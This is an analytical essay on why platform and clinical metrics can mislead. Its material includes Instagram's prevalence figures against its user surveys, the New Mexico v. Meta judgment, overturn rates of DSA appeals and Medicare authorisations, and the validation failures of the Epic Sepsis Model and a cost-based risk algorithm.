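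The 51.6% is not an estimate of how many people Instagram harmed. The list includes bullying, self-harm and unwanted sexual advances, but nine of its 22 items are about the product or the way Instagram runs it, such as too many adverts, the app crashing, or too few people seeing one's posts. With five questions drawn evenly from the list, a respondent had a 95% chance of getting at least one of those nine. Someone who had seen too many adverts and nothing worse would count towards the 51.6%. The figure might also miss a person who was bullied but got no question about bullying. The answers about individual problems are therefore more useful than the total.

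On 5 October 2021, Béjar emailed Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and other senior managers about the survey. He wrote that 51% of users had had a bad or harmful experience in the past seven days, that 1% of those people reported it, and that 2% of the reports led Instagram to remove the content. Out of a million users, 510,000 would have a bad experience, 5,100 would report it and about 100 would get the content removed. Some of the gap between bad experiences and reports is to be expected, because users can't report an app crash as a rule-breaking post, but the figures still suggest that Instagram would learn little from reports alone. According to Instagram, people most often responded to a bad experience by blocking or muting the account, and next most often by closing the app.

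The email also overstated the figures for teenagers. It said that 24.4% of 13- to 15-year-olds had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, but that was the percentage among those who had had at least one bad experience. That group made up 54.1% of the age group, so the share of all 13- to 15-year-olds is 0.244 × 0.541, or 13%. This matches the revised figure in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), which Béjar gave to a US Senate subcommittee. The same correction gives about 12% who were targets of bullying and 21% who felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts. The Washington Examiner's *Meta whistleblower testifies that executives failed to react to teenage struggles* reports that 26% of under-16s had seen hostility towards someone because of race, religion or identity.

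Averages for the age group don't show the large differences between girls and boys. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys had felt worse about themselves, while 14.4% of boys and 8.6% of girls had been bullied.

### Converting views into people

At first sight, a bullying prevalence of 0.05% seems incompatible with a survey in which 12% of young teenagers were bullied in a single week. But prevalence is a share of views and the survey result is a share of people, and people view a great many posts. Suppose someone views 1,000 items a week. If each view carries an independent 0.05% risk, the chance of seeing at least one violation is

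1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1000 = 39%.

For someone who views 200 items a week, the chance is about 10%, and for someone who views 5,000 it is 92%.

Risk isn't spread evenly across users, and prevalence doesn't show how it is spread. When 1,000 people each view 1,000 items in a week and prevalence is 0.05%, 500 of their million views are violations. If nobody sees more than one, half the group sees a violation that week. If the violations reach only 50 people, who see ten each, the share is 5%. The second case, where a small group sees violations repeatedly, may be more dangerous.

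The survey question closest to prevalence is whether people had seen someone bully another user. Among 22- to 26-year-olds, 31.1% said they had in the past week, as did 10.6% of people aged 45 or over. Both results are possible at a prevalence of 0.05% if people view about 1,000 items a week, so the survey percentages can be much higher than the prevalence figure without either being wrong. The survey respondents and Meta's reviewers may still have had different posts in mind, because respondents may have counted a comment that the rules allow and missed a violation that a reviewer would have counted.

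### Harm that the rules leave out

The stronger evidence against prevalence as a measure of safety is that some of what upsets users breaks no rule. Attractive holiday photos can make a teenager feel worse about herself, but no rule forbids them. Even where a rule exists, it may not cover the behaviour that upsets people. When Béjar's 16-year-old daughter posted about cars, someone commented "Get back to the kitchen." Béjar told Zuckerberg in an email that the comment was deeply upsetting to her and "far from being policy violating".

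A figure based on views of public posts would also miss most unwanted sexual advances. Of the people who had received them, 68.6% said it had happened in direct messages, and 93.8% did not know the sender. Béjar told the Senate subcommittee that in September 2023 he and the teenagers he knew could still find no way for a minor to flag a conversation as containing such advances.

Facebook had evidence of this kind long before the survey. Béjar testified that before 2015, well over 90% of the problems users reported did not technically violate policy. In half of the cases that teenagers rated most intense, the content looked harmless to Facebook's staff. A study of photo reports by 13- and 14-year-olds in late 2012, done with researchers at Yale, fits this account. Most only wanted to remove their own name from a picture. Of those who wanted Facebook to take the picture down, 71% said they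 just didn't like it, 16% said it was harmful and might damage their reputation, and 13% said it didn't belong on Facebook. Most of these requests were about embarrassment or a bad photo, so not every report outside the rules is evidence of serious harm, but more teenagers said the picture might harm them than said it didn't belong on the site.

These findings don't show how much of the distress on Instagram in 2021 came from content that the rules allowed. Béjar's email said that nobody at the company knew. He asked whether Meta's policies might cover only "a single digit percentage" of what was harming people, but he had no measurement to support that figure. Two years later he told the Senate that Meta's approach dealt with a fraction of a percent of the harm. The figures in his testimony don't establish that either, because they don't link people's bad experiences to particular posts.

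Instagram could have measured the overlap by asking respondents to identify the post or message they had in mind and having reviewers judge it against the rules. The TRIPS team's goals for the next two years included finding a way to link answers to particular content. Such a link would let the company calculate what share of the content users experience as bullying is missing from its prevalence figure.

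Meta denies that the two sources conflict. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said in 2023 that prevalence and user surveys measure different things and that the company acts on both. In a press report that afridaynews (2023) reposted, he added that the survey covered users worldwide and did not precisely define unwanted advances. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, called self-reported surveys notoriously problematic in a deposition that became public in February 2026.

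These criticisms are partly right. The bullying question counted being insulted, disrespected or left out, so it covered much more than sustained abuse. About a third of respondents did not finish the survey, and Instagram knows the ages only of those who did. People may also misremember what happened within the last seven days. But a vague definition matters less if the aim is to find out what upsets people, since a strict one would bring back the company's own idea of harm. Meta's researchers also designed the questions to be comparable over time. If people interpret "unwanted sexual advances" in the same loose way each year, a rise or fall in how many report them is still informative.

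### Did Instagram's safety work reduce bad experiences?

A gap between two figures at one time doesn't mean they are diverging. Instagram's bullying prevalence improved slightly between 2021 and 2022, but only a second, comparable survey could show whether harm had fallen too. Instagram planned another round of its survey for December 2021.

The first survey included an experiment to test whether Instagram's safety work had improved users' experience. Instagram had kept a *holdout group* of users who did not receive the changes that its safety and wellbeing teams made in the first half of 2021. The survey covered both this group and ordinary users, with a sample large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. If the changes had noticeably improved people's experience, ordinary users should have reported fewer problems than the holdout group.

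Instagram found significant improvements in only two of the issues that the teams had worked on: disturbing violent images and difficulty posting pictures or videos. Worries about how Instagram uses personal data were significantly more common among ordinary users than in the holdout group.

This is a better test than comparing two quarters, because anything that affected all users, such as a news story about bullying, should have affected both groups. But it probably understates the benefit of some changes. If Instagram discourages a bully from posting, people in the holdout group are spared the abuse too, so the comparison misses that benefit. Half a year's work may also have had effects smaller than one point. The result shows that the teams' work made little difference that users could notice within a few months. To show that the company's prevalence figures were misleading, the researchers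 would also need the change in prevalence for each group over the same period.

### New Mexico v. Meta

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, took the dispute over these figures to court in December 2023 by suing Meta. The state argued that Meta had misled young people about the risks of its platforms, and that the platforms were a *public nuisance*, meaning that they unreasonably interfered with rights shared by the whole community. A jury heard the first claim in February and March 2026. It found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million.

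Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided the nuisance claim after a second trial in May. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), issued on 6 August, held that Meta had substantially contributed to a mental health crisis among the state's young people and to their sexual exploitation. It ordered the company to pay another $567 million into a fund for prevention, screening and treatment. Meta has announced an appeal.

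The court found that the reports in which Meta publishes prevalence were "insufficient to disclose" the risks to young users or to correct Meta's misrepresentations. One reason was that users had to go through several menus to find the reports and didn't see them when signing up. The other was what the reports measure. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, testified that they assess "Meta's own compliance with its own ability to detect problems" and don't show teenagers how often users encounter suicide content, eating disorders or sexual exploitation.

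The court did not find that Meta had miscalculated prevalence or should stop using the figure, and it did not decide whether surveys are more accurate. The judgment doesn't mention TRIPS or BEEF, although Béjar was a witness. The court based its findings about harm mainly on evidence from outside the company, including state health surveys, hospital staff, teachers and police. One expert, Zachary Ward, estimated that 21% of the New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 who had a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. Meta's experts replied that the research doesn't definitively establish that social media causes such harm, but the court considered their approach too restrictive. Ward's estimate covers social media as a whole, so it can't show how much harm came from Instagram, or how much of that came from posts that broke its rules.

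The remedies change how Meta must handle complaints more than what it must measure. In New Mexico, Meta must provide a visible way to report child sexual exploitation, and a person must review each report within 48 hours. Meta must also provide a simple tool for reporting unwanted sexual advances, in language suited to teenagers, and respond promptly to reports. This fills the gap Béjar described in 2023. At least once a week, Meta must show teenagers a banner with links to its safety information. One link goes to the Transparency Center, which contains the prevalence reports the court had found inadequate.

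The state also asked for an independent child safety monitor, but the court refused. Judge Biedscheid compared Meta to a polluting factory, where a monitor would normally test for named pollutants against set limits. The state's proposal would have let the monitor choose both. The court preferred requirements that it could check objectively. One requires Meta to improve its detection rate for new child sexual abuse material by at least 5% over the five years of the order. This target is easy to enforce, but Meta could meet it without reducing the abuse children suffer.

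### Testing what the ranking algorithm adds

Judge Biedscheid didn't order Meta to change its algorithms, partly because ordering changes would probably violate free speech protections. Arvind Narayanan, an expert on these systems, had testified that Meta designs them to maximise engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and that it could instead ask users more often what they value. A survey like BEEF can't show how much difference that would make, because it doesn't separate the algorithm's effects from the effects of what people post and whom they follow.

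In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 users of Twitter, now called X, for an experiment published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. A browser extension collected the top tweets from each person's algorithmically ranked feed and the latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated both sets in shuffled order. Because each person rated both, differences between people could not explain the results.

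Among political tweets, 62% in the ranked feed expressed anger and 46% were hostile to the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Readers felt slightly worse about the other side after reading the political tweets the algorithm chose, by 0.17 standard deviations. They slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones. A tweet can be angry and hostile without breaking any rule, so an algorithm could promote such tweets without raising the prevalence of rule-breaking content.

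The study measured immediate reactions, so it can't show whether anyone came to lasting harm. When the researchers reordered the tweets by participants' stated preferences, anger and hostility fell, but the new order favoured tweets that agreed with the reader's own politics.

A longer experiment suggests that users may not notice some effects of an algorithm. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the ranked feed moved towards more conservative opinions on several issues. Those who switched away from it did not move back to a comparable degree, apparently because they kept following accounts that the algorithm had led them to. A change of political opinion isn't harm in itself, and people who have changed their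 minds have no reason to complain. But experiments that only switch an algorithm off may miss some of its effects, because those effects may persist afterwards.

### Do platforms act on what users tell them?

Users of recommender systems can also object to individual items as they see them. YouTube, for instance, has buttons for disliking a video, marking it "not interested" or blocking recommendations from its channel. Each click is a small complaint that takes far less effort than a formal report.

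Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) tested whether YouTube responds when users reject a recommended video. 22,722 volunteers used a browser extension that added a button for rejecting recommendations. The extension randomly assigned each volunteer to a group, which determined what message it sent YouTube when they pressed the button. For a control group, it sent nothing. The researchers then used a model trained on human judgments to find later recommendations that resembled the rejected videos.

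Compared with sending no feedback, blocking the channel prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations, and removing the video from the viewing history prevented 29%. Disliking a video prevented 12%, and "not interested" prevented 11%. YouTube objected that it doesn't intend the buttons to block whole topics, because that might leave people seeing mostly views they already hold. The volunteers chose to install the extension, so they may not have been typical users. The researchers measured whether videos were similar, which doesn't show that they were harmful.

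Even if YouTube is right not to block whole topics, it could use the clicks that reject videos to check its safety figures. It already knows how many people saw each video and how many rejected it. Reviewers could examine a random sample of rejected videos that break no rule. Many would probably be boring, but others would have distressed people without being counted in the violative view rate.

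## What does a successful appeal prove about the system that made the decision?

An appeal gets closer attention than a click on YouTube's "not interested" button because a reviewer re-examines the particular decision the user contests and either upholds or reverses it. The *overturn rate* is the share of reviewed appeals that lead to a reversal.

In the year to March 2026, an independent body that hears appeals against social media companies overturned 59% of the decisions it reviewed. The companies' overall error rate may be different, because few users appeal and those who do may not be typical. A reviewer may also reverse a decision that was reasonable when the company made it.

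### From the first decision to outside review

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users two ways to challenge a platform's decision without going to court. People who reported a post can also challenge a decision to leave it up. First, software or a human moderator compares the post with the platform's rules. If the platform restricts the post, Article 17 requires it to tell the user why and how to object. The resulting record shows what the platform did and under which rule, but not whether the decision was right.

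Article 20 of the Digital Services Act lets users complain to the platform, which then reviews its own decision. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed in this way. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 and finds that they fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. Both sources show that platforms reverse millions of decisions after users object, but their totals may cover different services, so they don't establish that reversals are becoming more common.

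Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The platform must engage in good faith and pay the costs whoever wins, but it doesn't have to follow the body's decision. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System*, count eleven such bodies, all free for users.

In December 2025 a Czech photographer went to Appeals Centre Europe, an out-of-court dispute settlement body in Dublin, after Facebook removed an artistic nude. The reviewers found that the picture, in which both nipples were blurred, complied with Meta's rules. They recommended restoring it for adults, and Meta did so in March 2026. Often there is no record of what happened after a recommendation, because platforms don't consistently tell the Appeals Centre whether they have followed it. The European Commission's *Study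 on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which outside researchers completed in November 2026, treats this as one of the system's five main problem areas.

### Reviewed cases and default decisions

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* covers more than 10,200 decisions. The reviewers saw the content in 2,907 of these cases. They overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 and upheld it in 1,193. In the other 7,378 cases the platform did not provide the content, so the Appeals Centre made a *default decision* in the user's favour. The overturn rate among reviewed cases is

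1,714 ÷ (1,714 + 1,193) = 59%.

Counting the default decisions as well gives

(1,714 + 7,378) ÷ 10,285 = 88%.

Only the first figure bears on the platforms' accuracy. In a default decision, nobody outside the platform has compared the content with the rules, so the result shows only that the platform failed to send it. Platforms sometimes explain this by saying they can't find the post that led to a suspension. YouTube said it had withheld content because of privacy safeguards, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. The problem continued between October 2025 and September 2026, when Google supplied two of the more than 850 items requested from it, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026).

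The share of cases decided by default rather than after review varies greatly by type of dispute. The approximate numbers of default decisions in this table are calculated from the Appeals Centre's totals.

| What the platform did | Cases reviewed | Overturn rate after review | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left reported content up | More than 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| Removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
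| Suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |

Suspensions have the lowest overturn rate of the three, but counting default decisions would give them the highest, at about 98%. An analyst using that figure would conclude that platforms are worst at suspending accounts, although the reviewed cases suggest the opposite.

The reviewed cases may be a biased sample. The 59% figure is too low if platforms tend to withhold content when they expect to lose, and too high if they tend to lose track of content in cases they would have won. Without seeing the missing content, an analyst can only say that the reviewers would have overturned between 17% of the decisions, if the platforms were right in all 7,378 default cases, and 88%, if they were wrong in all of them.

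Other dispute bodies' figures need the same care. User Rights, a body based in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded in 2025, and in 72.1% of those where it carried out a full legal review. These figures come from *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues, two of whom work for User Rights. Of the disputes over restricted content where the platform should have supplied the material, User Rights decided 66% on the basis of missing information, nearly always in the user's favour.

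User Rights also lets a platform reverse its decision at the start of the proceedings. Platforms did so in 35.8% of completed cases, but the share ranged from about 2% at one platform to more than half at another. If a platform quickly concedes its obvious mistakes, the cases left for full review will be harder, and its overturn rate there may differ from a less cooperative platform's for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Case selection also affects the overturn rate of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review some of its decisions, because the Board chooses its own cases.

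### What an overturn rate implies about all decisions

Even if a reviewer saw every appealed case, most decisions would remain unreviewed because nobody appealed. Suppose people appeal a share *a* of decisions, and reviewers overturn a share *o* of those appeals. Let *u* be the share of unappealed decisions that the reviewers would also have overturned. The error rate among all decisions is then

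error rate = a × o + (1 − a) × u.

Appeals provide no information about *u*, the error rate among unappealed decisions, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If *a* is the share of decisions appealed and *o* is the share of appeals that succeed, the overall error rate is at least *a* × *o*, if every unappealed decision was right, and at most *a* × *o* + (1 − *a*), if every one was wrong. These bounds hold only if the reviewers' judgments are correct.

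Both shares are public for Medicare Advantage, the version of the US Medicare health programme that private insurers run. Nearly all its members need their insurer's approval before some kinds of treatment, and some insurers use AI to review the requests. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed themselves in 80.7% of the appeals. The lower bound is

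0.115 × 0.807 = 9.3%,

and the upper bound is

0.093 + (1 − 0.115) = 97.8%.

The insurers reversed about 380,000 denials. Nobody appealed another 3.6 million, and based on these figures, anywhere from none to all of those could have been wrong.

The gap between the bounds on the error rate is always 1 − a, the share of decisions not appealed, which here is 88.5 percentage points. A higher overturn rate raises both bounds by the same amount. At the insurer Kaiser, patients appealed only 1.6% of denials and won 51% of the appeals, so its error rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 99.2%.

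Wide bounds make it risky to compare systems by their overturn rates. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, reviewers reversed 28.7% of appealed denials in 2022, compared with 80.7% in the other programme. But patients or their doctors appealed only 6.4% of all traditional Medicare denials, so the bounds on its error rate run from 1.8% to 95.4%. Its error rate could be the same as the other programme's, or higher. The two programmes also require advance approval for different treatments.

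An analyst can lower the upper bound by assuming that unappealed denials are no more likely to be wrong than appealed ones. Then *u* is at most *o*, and the error rate in Medicare Advantage is at most 80.7%. The assumption is plausible if patients and doctors mostly appeal strong cases. It fails if the people with the best cases are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can.

Between 2019 and 2024, the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, yet the overturn rate stayed above 80% every year. If only the earlier appellants had had good cases, the additional appeals should have failed more often and lowered that rate. This suggests that at least some of the denials that nobody appealed would have been overturned too, though the rules on approvals also changed during those years.

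The bounds cover only denials. Insurers fully approved 48.7 million requests in 2024, and a patient who gets the requested treatment has no reason to appeal, even if the treatment is unnecessary or harmful. An insurer that approved everything would have no wrongful denials, and appeals would not reveal any harm that resulted. The DSA partly solves this by letting people challenge decisions to leave content up as well as removals, but someone still has to notice the content and report it.

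### Audits and comparisons over time

The surest way to narrow the bounds is a *random audit*, in which experts review decisions drawn at random, whether or not anyone complained about them. Suppose an auditor checks 400 randomly chosen denials that nobody appealed and finds that 80 were wrong. The estimate of *u* is 20%, and the error rate among all denials becomes

0.093 + 0.885 × 0.20 = 27%.

Allowing for sampling error, the range is about 24% to 30%. The auditor's 400 reviews cut the uncertainty from 88.5 percentage points to about 7. Hundreds of thousands of appeals couldn't do this, because none of them concerned decisions that people had accepted.

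Even without an audit, a change in the overturn rate can be informative. If the same share of people appeal each year, with the same kinds of case, a rise in the rate suggests that the system is making more mistakes, though in practice the mix of cases rarely stays the same.

The Appeals Centre's overturn rate rose from 59% in the year to March 2026 to 74% in the year to September, two periods that overlap by six months. Over the same months, disputes about scams overtook every other category. Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud and scam content* reports that reviewers found a violation in 86% of more than 1,000 cases where a platform had left up a suspected scam. Growth in a category with such a high overturn rate can raise the overall rate by itself. Suppose reviewers overturn the platform's decision in 52% of 100 disputes about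 removals and 86% of 100 disputes about scams, for an overall rate of 69%. If the following year brings 50 disputes about removals and 150 about scams, the overall rate rises to 77.5%, even though the platforms are as accurate as before in both categories.

Comparing scams only with scams avoids this problem if there are enough cases. The overturn rate for suspected scams that platforms had left up rose from 80% to 86%, but the earlier rate came from 45 decisions, so chance could easily explain the rise.

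Even within a single category, an overturn rate can combine two opposite kinds of mistake. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report November 2024 to August 2025* gives an overturn rate of 50% for hate speech. In the year to March 2026 it was 69%. In that later period, reviewers overturned 70% of decisions to leave reported hate speech up and 45% of decisions to remove posts as hate speech. About 95% of the cases were decisions to leave posts up. If removals made up more of the earlier cases, the combined rate could have risen without any change in how well platforms apply their rules.

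The overturn rate also depends on who sends the cases. Three organisations that campaign against hate speech, in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, supplied more than 1,000 of the 2,907 cases reviewed in the year to March 2026. Reviewers overturned 68% of the decisions these groups challenged. Without those cases, the overall overturn rate would have been about 54% instead of 59%. Campaign groups look for content that platforms have missed, often in smaller languages, and some are collecting cases to support calls for change. Reviewers overturned 84% of the decisions the Slovak group challenged. Most of its cases concerned posts in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that the platforms had never assessed. This is good evidence that moderation in Slovak deserves an audit, but it doesn't show what share of all decisions about Slovak posts are wrong, because the group chose which posts to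 submit.

Charging a fee for appeals can change who appeals. Sullivan and colleagues, one of whom leads an industry partnership on online safety, describe a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec that influenced the DSA. Participants played a game that imitated content moderation. Moderation became more accurate when an outside body could make binding decisions on disputes and complainants had to pay it a substantial fee, which they got back only if they won. The final version of the law made the decisions non-binding and the fee optional, and competition between the bodies has since reduced the fee to zero.

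A fee discourages people who expect to lose, so removing it should bring in more weak cases and lower the overturn rate. Hungary's dispute body dropped a charge of about 10 euros in March 2026. If its overturn rate then fell, that could mean that platforms had improved or that more people had filed weak cases. Competition between dispute bodies could in principle reward those that side with users, since users choose where to take a dispute.

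Easier complaint forms have a similar effect. On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made Meta's promises to simplify reporting and appeals binding. Users will reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Meta has four months to comply. If Meta's overturn rate changes in spring 2027, an analyst should first check whether the number and type of appeals changed too.

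### Error, interpretation or new evidence

Some reversals correct a clear mistake. Facebook removed a picture of someone in Poland examining himself for testicular cancer. Meta's nudity rules make an exception for self-examination, so the original decision misapplied them. If many reversals are like this, the operator has good reason to retrain its moderators or adjust its software.

In other cases, the reviewer may have evidence that the first decision-maker lacked. KFF notes that a successful appeal against an insurer might mean that the first request lacked the necessary documents. Suppose a doctor requests a scan without attaching the test results that justify it. The insurer refuses, the doctor appeals with the results, and the insurer approves. The refusal was consistent with the file, so a model that scored it as an error would learn from an incorrect label. The patient still had to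 wait, and if this happens often, the cause may be a request form that doesn't require the results. Better judgment by the reviewer or the AI system would not fix that.

On social media, too, a moderator may see a slur in a post that the author can show was satire. User Rights passes the user's explanation to the platform at the start of a dispute, so a platform that reverses its decision may be reacting to context it didn't have before.

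Two competent reviewers with the same evidence can also disagree about how a rule applies, such as whether a post "dehumanises" a group. An operator can measure how often this happens by giving a second reviewer some of the same cases without revealing the first verdict. If the two reviewers disagree in 20% of cases, an overturn rate of 20% may reflect little more than the vagueness of the rule, but a rate of 70% would need another explanation.

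A platform's response to a reversal provides further evidence. When Meta or TikTok reverses its own decision after an internal complaint, it accepts that the decision should not stand, though it may sometimes give way to avoid the cost of a dispute. A reversal by an outside body doesn't show that the platform agrees. In the cases from the three campaign groups, the Appeals Centre knew of only a handful of decisions that the platforms had carried out. The platforms had rejected the others or not responded. At User Rights, the content ended up as recommended in nearly 90% of TikTok's cases and about 13% of Meta's, but these percentages don't show whether Meta disagreed with the reasoning or simply ignored it.

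Operators could learn much more from appeals by recording why each decision changed, because a single overturn rate combines different causes. A count of misapplied rules would help them find faulty moderation, a count of late documents would point to poor forms, and repeated disagreements about one phrase would identify a rule that needs rewriting.

### Meta's January 2025 policy change

Appeals Centre Europe checks whether a decision followed the platform's own policy. It considers human rights when interpreting exceptions, but it doesn't assess whether the policy protects people well enough. Prevalence is also measured against that policy, so a company that loosens its rules can improve both its appeal results and its prevalence figure without changing anything users see.

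On 7 January 2025, Meta loosened its hate speech policy, which it now calls "Hateful Conduct", to permit more speech on subjects such as immigration and gender. For example, users may now allege that people are mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation. Meta also said its automated systems would focus on illegal content and serious violations, and that it would wait for someone to report a post before acting on less serious ones. If nobody reports such a post, Meta makes no decision that anyone could appeal.

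Suppose, using invented numbers, that reviewers would overturn 70 of every 100 appealed decisions to leave reported posts up. The company then changes its rules to allow 30 of those 70 posts. If people bring the same 100 appeals, the overturn rate falls from 70% to 40%, which looks like a large gain in accuracy. Prevalence also falls, because fewer posts count as violations. But the people whom the posts insult still see all of them. An analyst who used appeals to check prevalence would be wrongly reassured, because both figures fell only as a result of the rule change.

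The Appeals Centre's data can't show how large this effect was at Meta. The Centre issued its first decisions in January 2025, so it has no overturn rate from before the change, and the mix of hate speech cases has shifted since.

An early Appeals Centre Europe case shows that reviewers have some room to look beyond a specific rule. A user in France asked for the removal of a Facebook post claiming that people who do not identify as strictly male or female should see a psychiatrist. Meta found no violation, but Appeals Centre Europe overturned that decision. It relied on the introduction to Meta's Hateful Conduct policy, which opposes harmful stereotypes, and on the company's stated principles of voice, dignity and safety. The decision exposed a conflict between Meta's general aims and what its moderators allow, but it doesn't show that the moderators misapplied the detailed rules. Reviewers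 can use this approach only while the company's stated aims remain broader than its rules.

The law is a standard that platforms can't rewrite. Under the DSA, users can also dispute a decision to leave up content they believe is illegal. But Appeals Centre Europe doesn't take disputes about illegal content, and much harmful content is lawful. According to the European Commission, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms.

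Failed appeals may be better evidence than successful ones of harm that the rules permit. In the year to March 2026, the Appeals Centre upheld 427 decisions to leave up posts that people had reported as hate speech. In each case, somebody objected strongly enough to appeal to an outside body, and a reviewer concluded that the platform's rules allowed the post. The overturn rate counts these appeals only as decisions that the platform got right. Some of the people who appealed may simply have disliked the author's politics. But if failed appeals about one subject multiplied soon after a company relaxed its rule on that subject, the company would have good reason to ask the people who appealed how the posts had affected them.

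## Can patient outcomes show that a clinical model has started to fail?

Hospitals record which patients develop an infection, return within a month or die, whether or not anyone complains or appeals. Many hospitals use *clinical prediction models*, software that estimates a patient's risk of some outcome from the medical record, to help staff decide whom to treat or watch more closely. Developers usually judge these models by how accurately they predict. Using hospital records, researchers have found serious faults in two widely used models that did well by their developers' measures. But doctors act on predictions and so change the outcomes, which can make a model that saves lives look as if it is failing or a harmful one look accurate.

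### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital software, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 to 20 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

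A common measure of such a model's accuracy is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic reported values of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 in which the patient had sepsis. Only 843 of the stays with an alert, or 12%, involved sepsis, and doctors had failed to give antibiotics promptly in just 183 of those.

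Much of the gap came from how Epic had defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic's figure therefore measured how well the model predicted that doctors would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

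*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) then examined whether the model gave doctors any warning they didn't already have. The study recalculated the model's accuracy on 77,582 stays at the same hospital between 2018 and 2020, excluding more and more of the later predictions. In the table, *sensitivity* is the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, and *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who had sepsis.

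| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before doctors ordered any related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The model used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. An alert at that point is correct but too late to help. The model did no better than chance when it was evaluated only on the period when a warning would have helped.

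According to Becker's Hospital Review, Epic replied that several organisations had published evidence that the model had helped patients in other clinical settings. A model could help patients even if it predicts poorly, since an alert may lead a nurse to check on a patient who needed attention. A hospital therefore has to measure both the model's accuracy and its effect on patients.

The model's accuracy also varied from place to place, ranging from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside evaluations, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). Epic released a second version in November 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients and which uses a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026)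 tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model on the same patients. When they counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

The new version therefore fixes many of the problems the Michigan studies found, though most of its alerts are still false. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

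### Predicting cost instead of illness

A model can also predict its target accurately when the target is the wrong one. Many American health systems give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complicated illnesses. They choose these patients with software that predicts who will need the most care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used product of this kind, which predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. The study compared the product's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital.

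The software predicted costs accurately for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But the scores badly understated how ill Black patients were. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of illnesses, so the more accurately the software predicted spending, the more it understated Black patients' illness. Their spending was lower partly because poverty and mistrust make it harder for them to get care.

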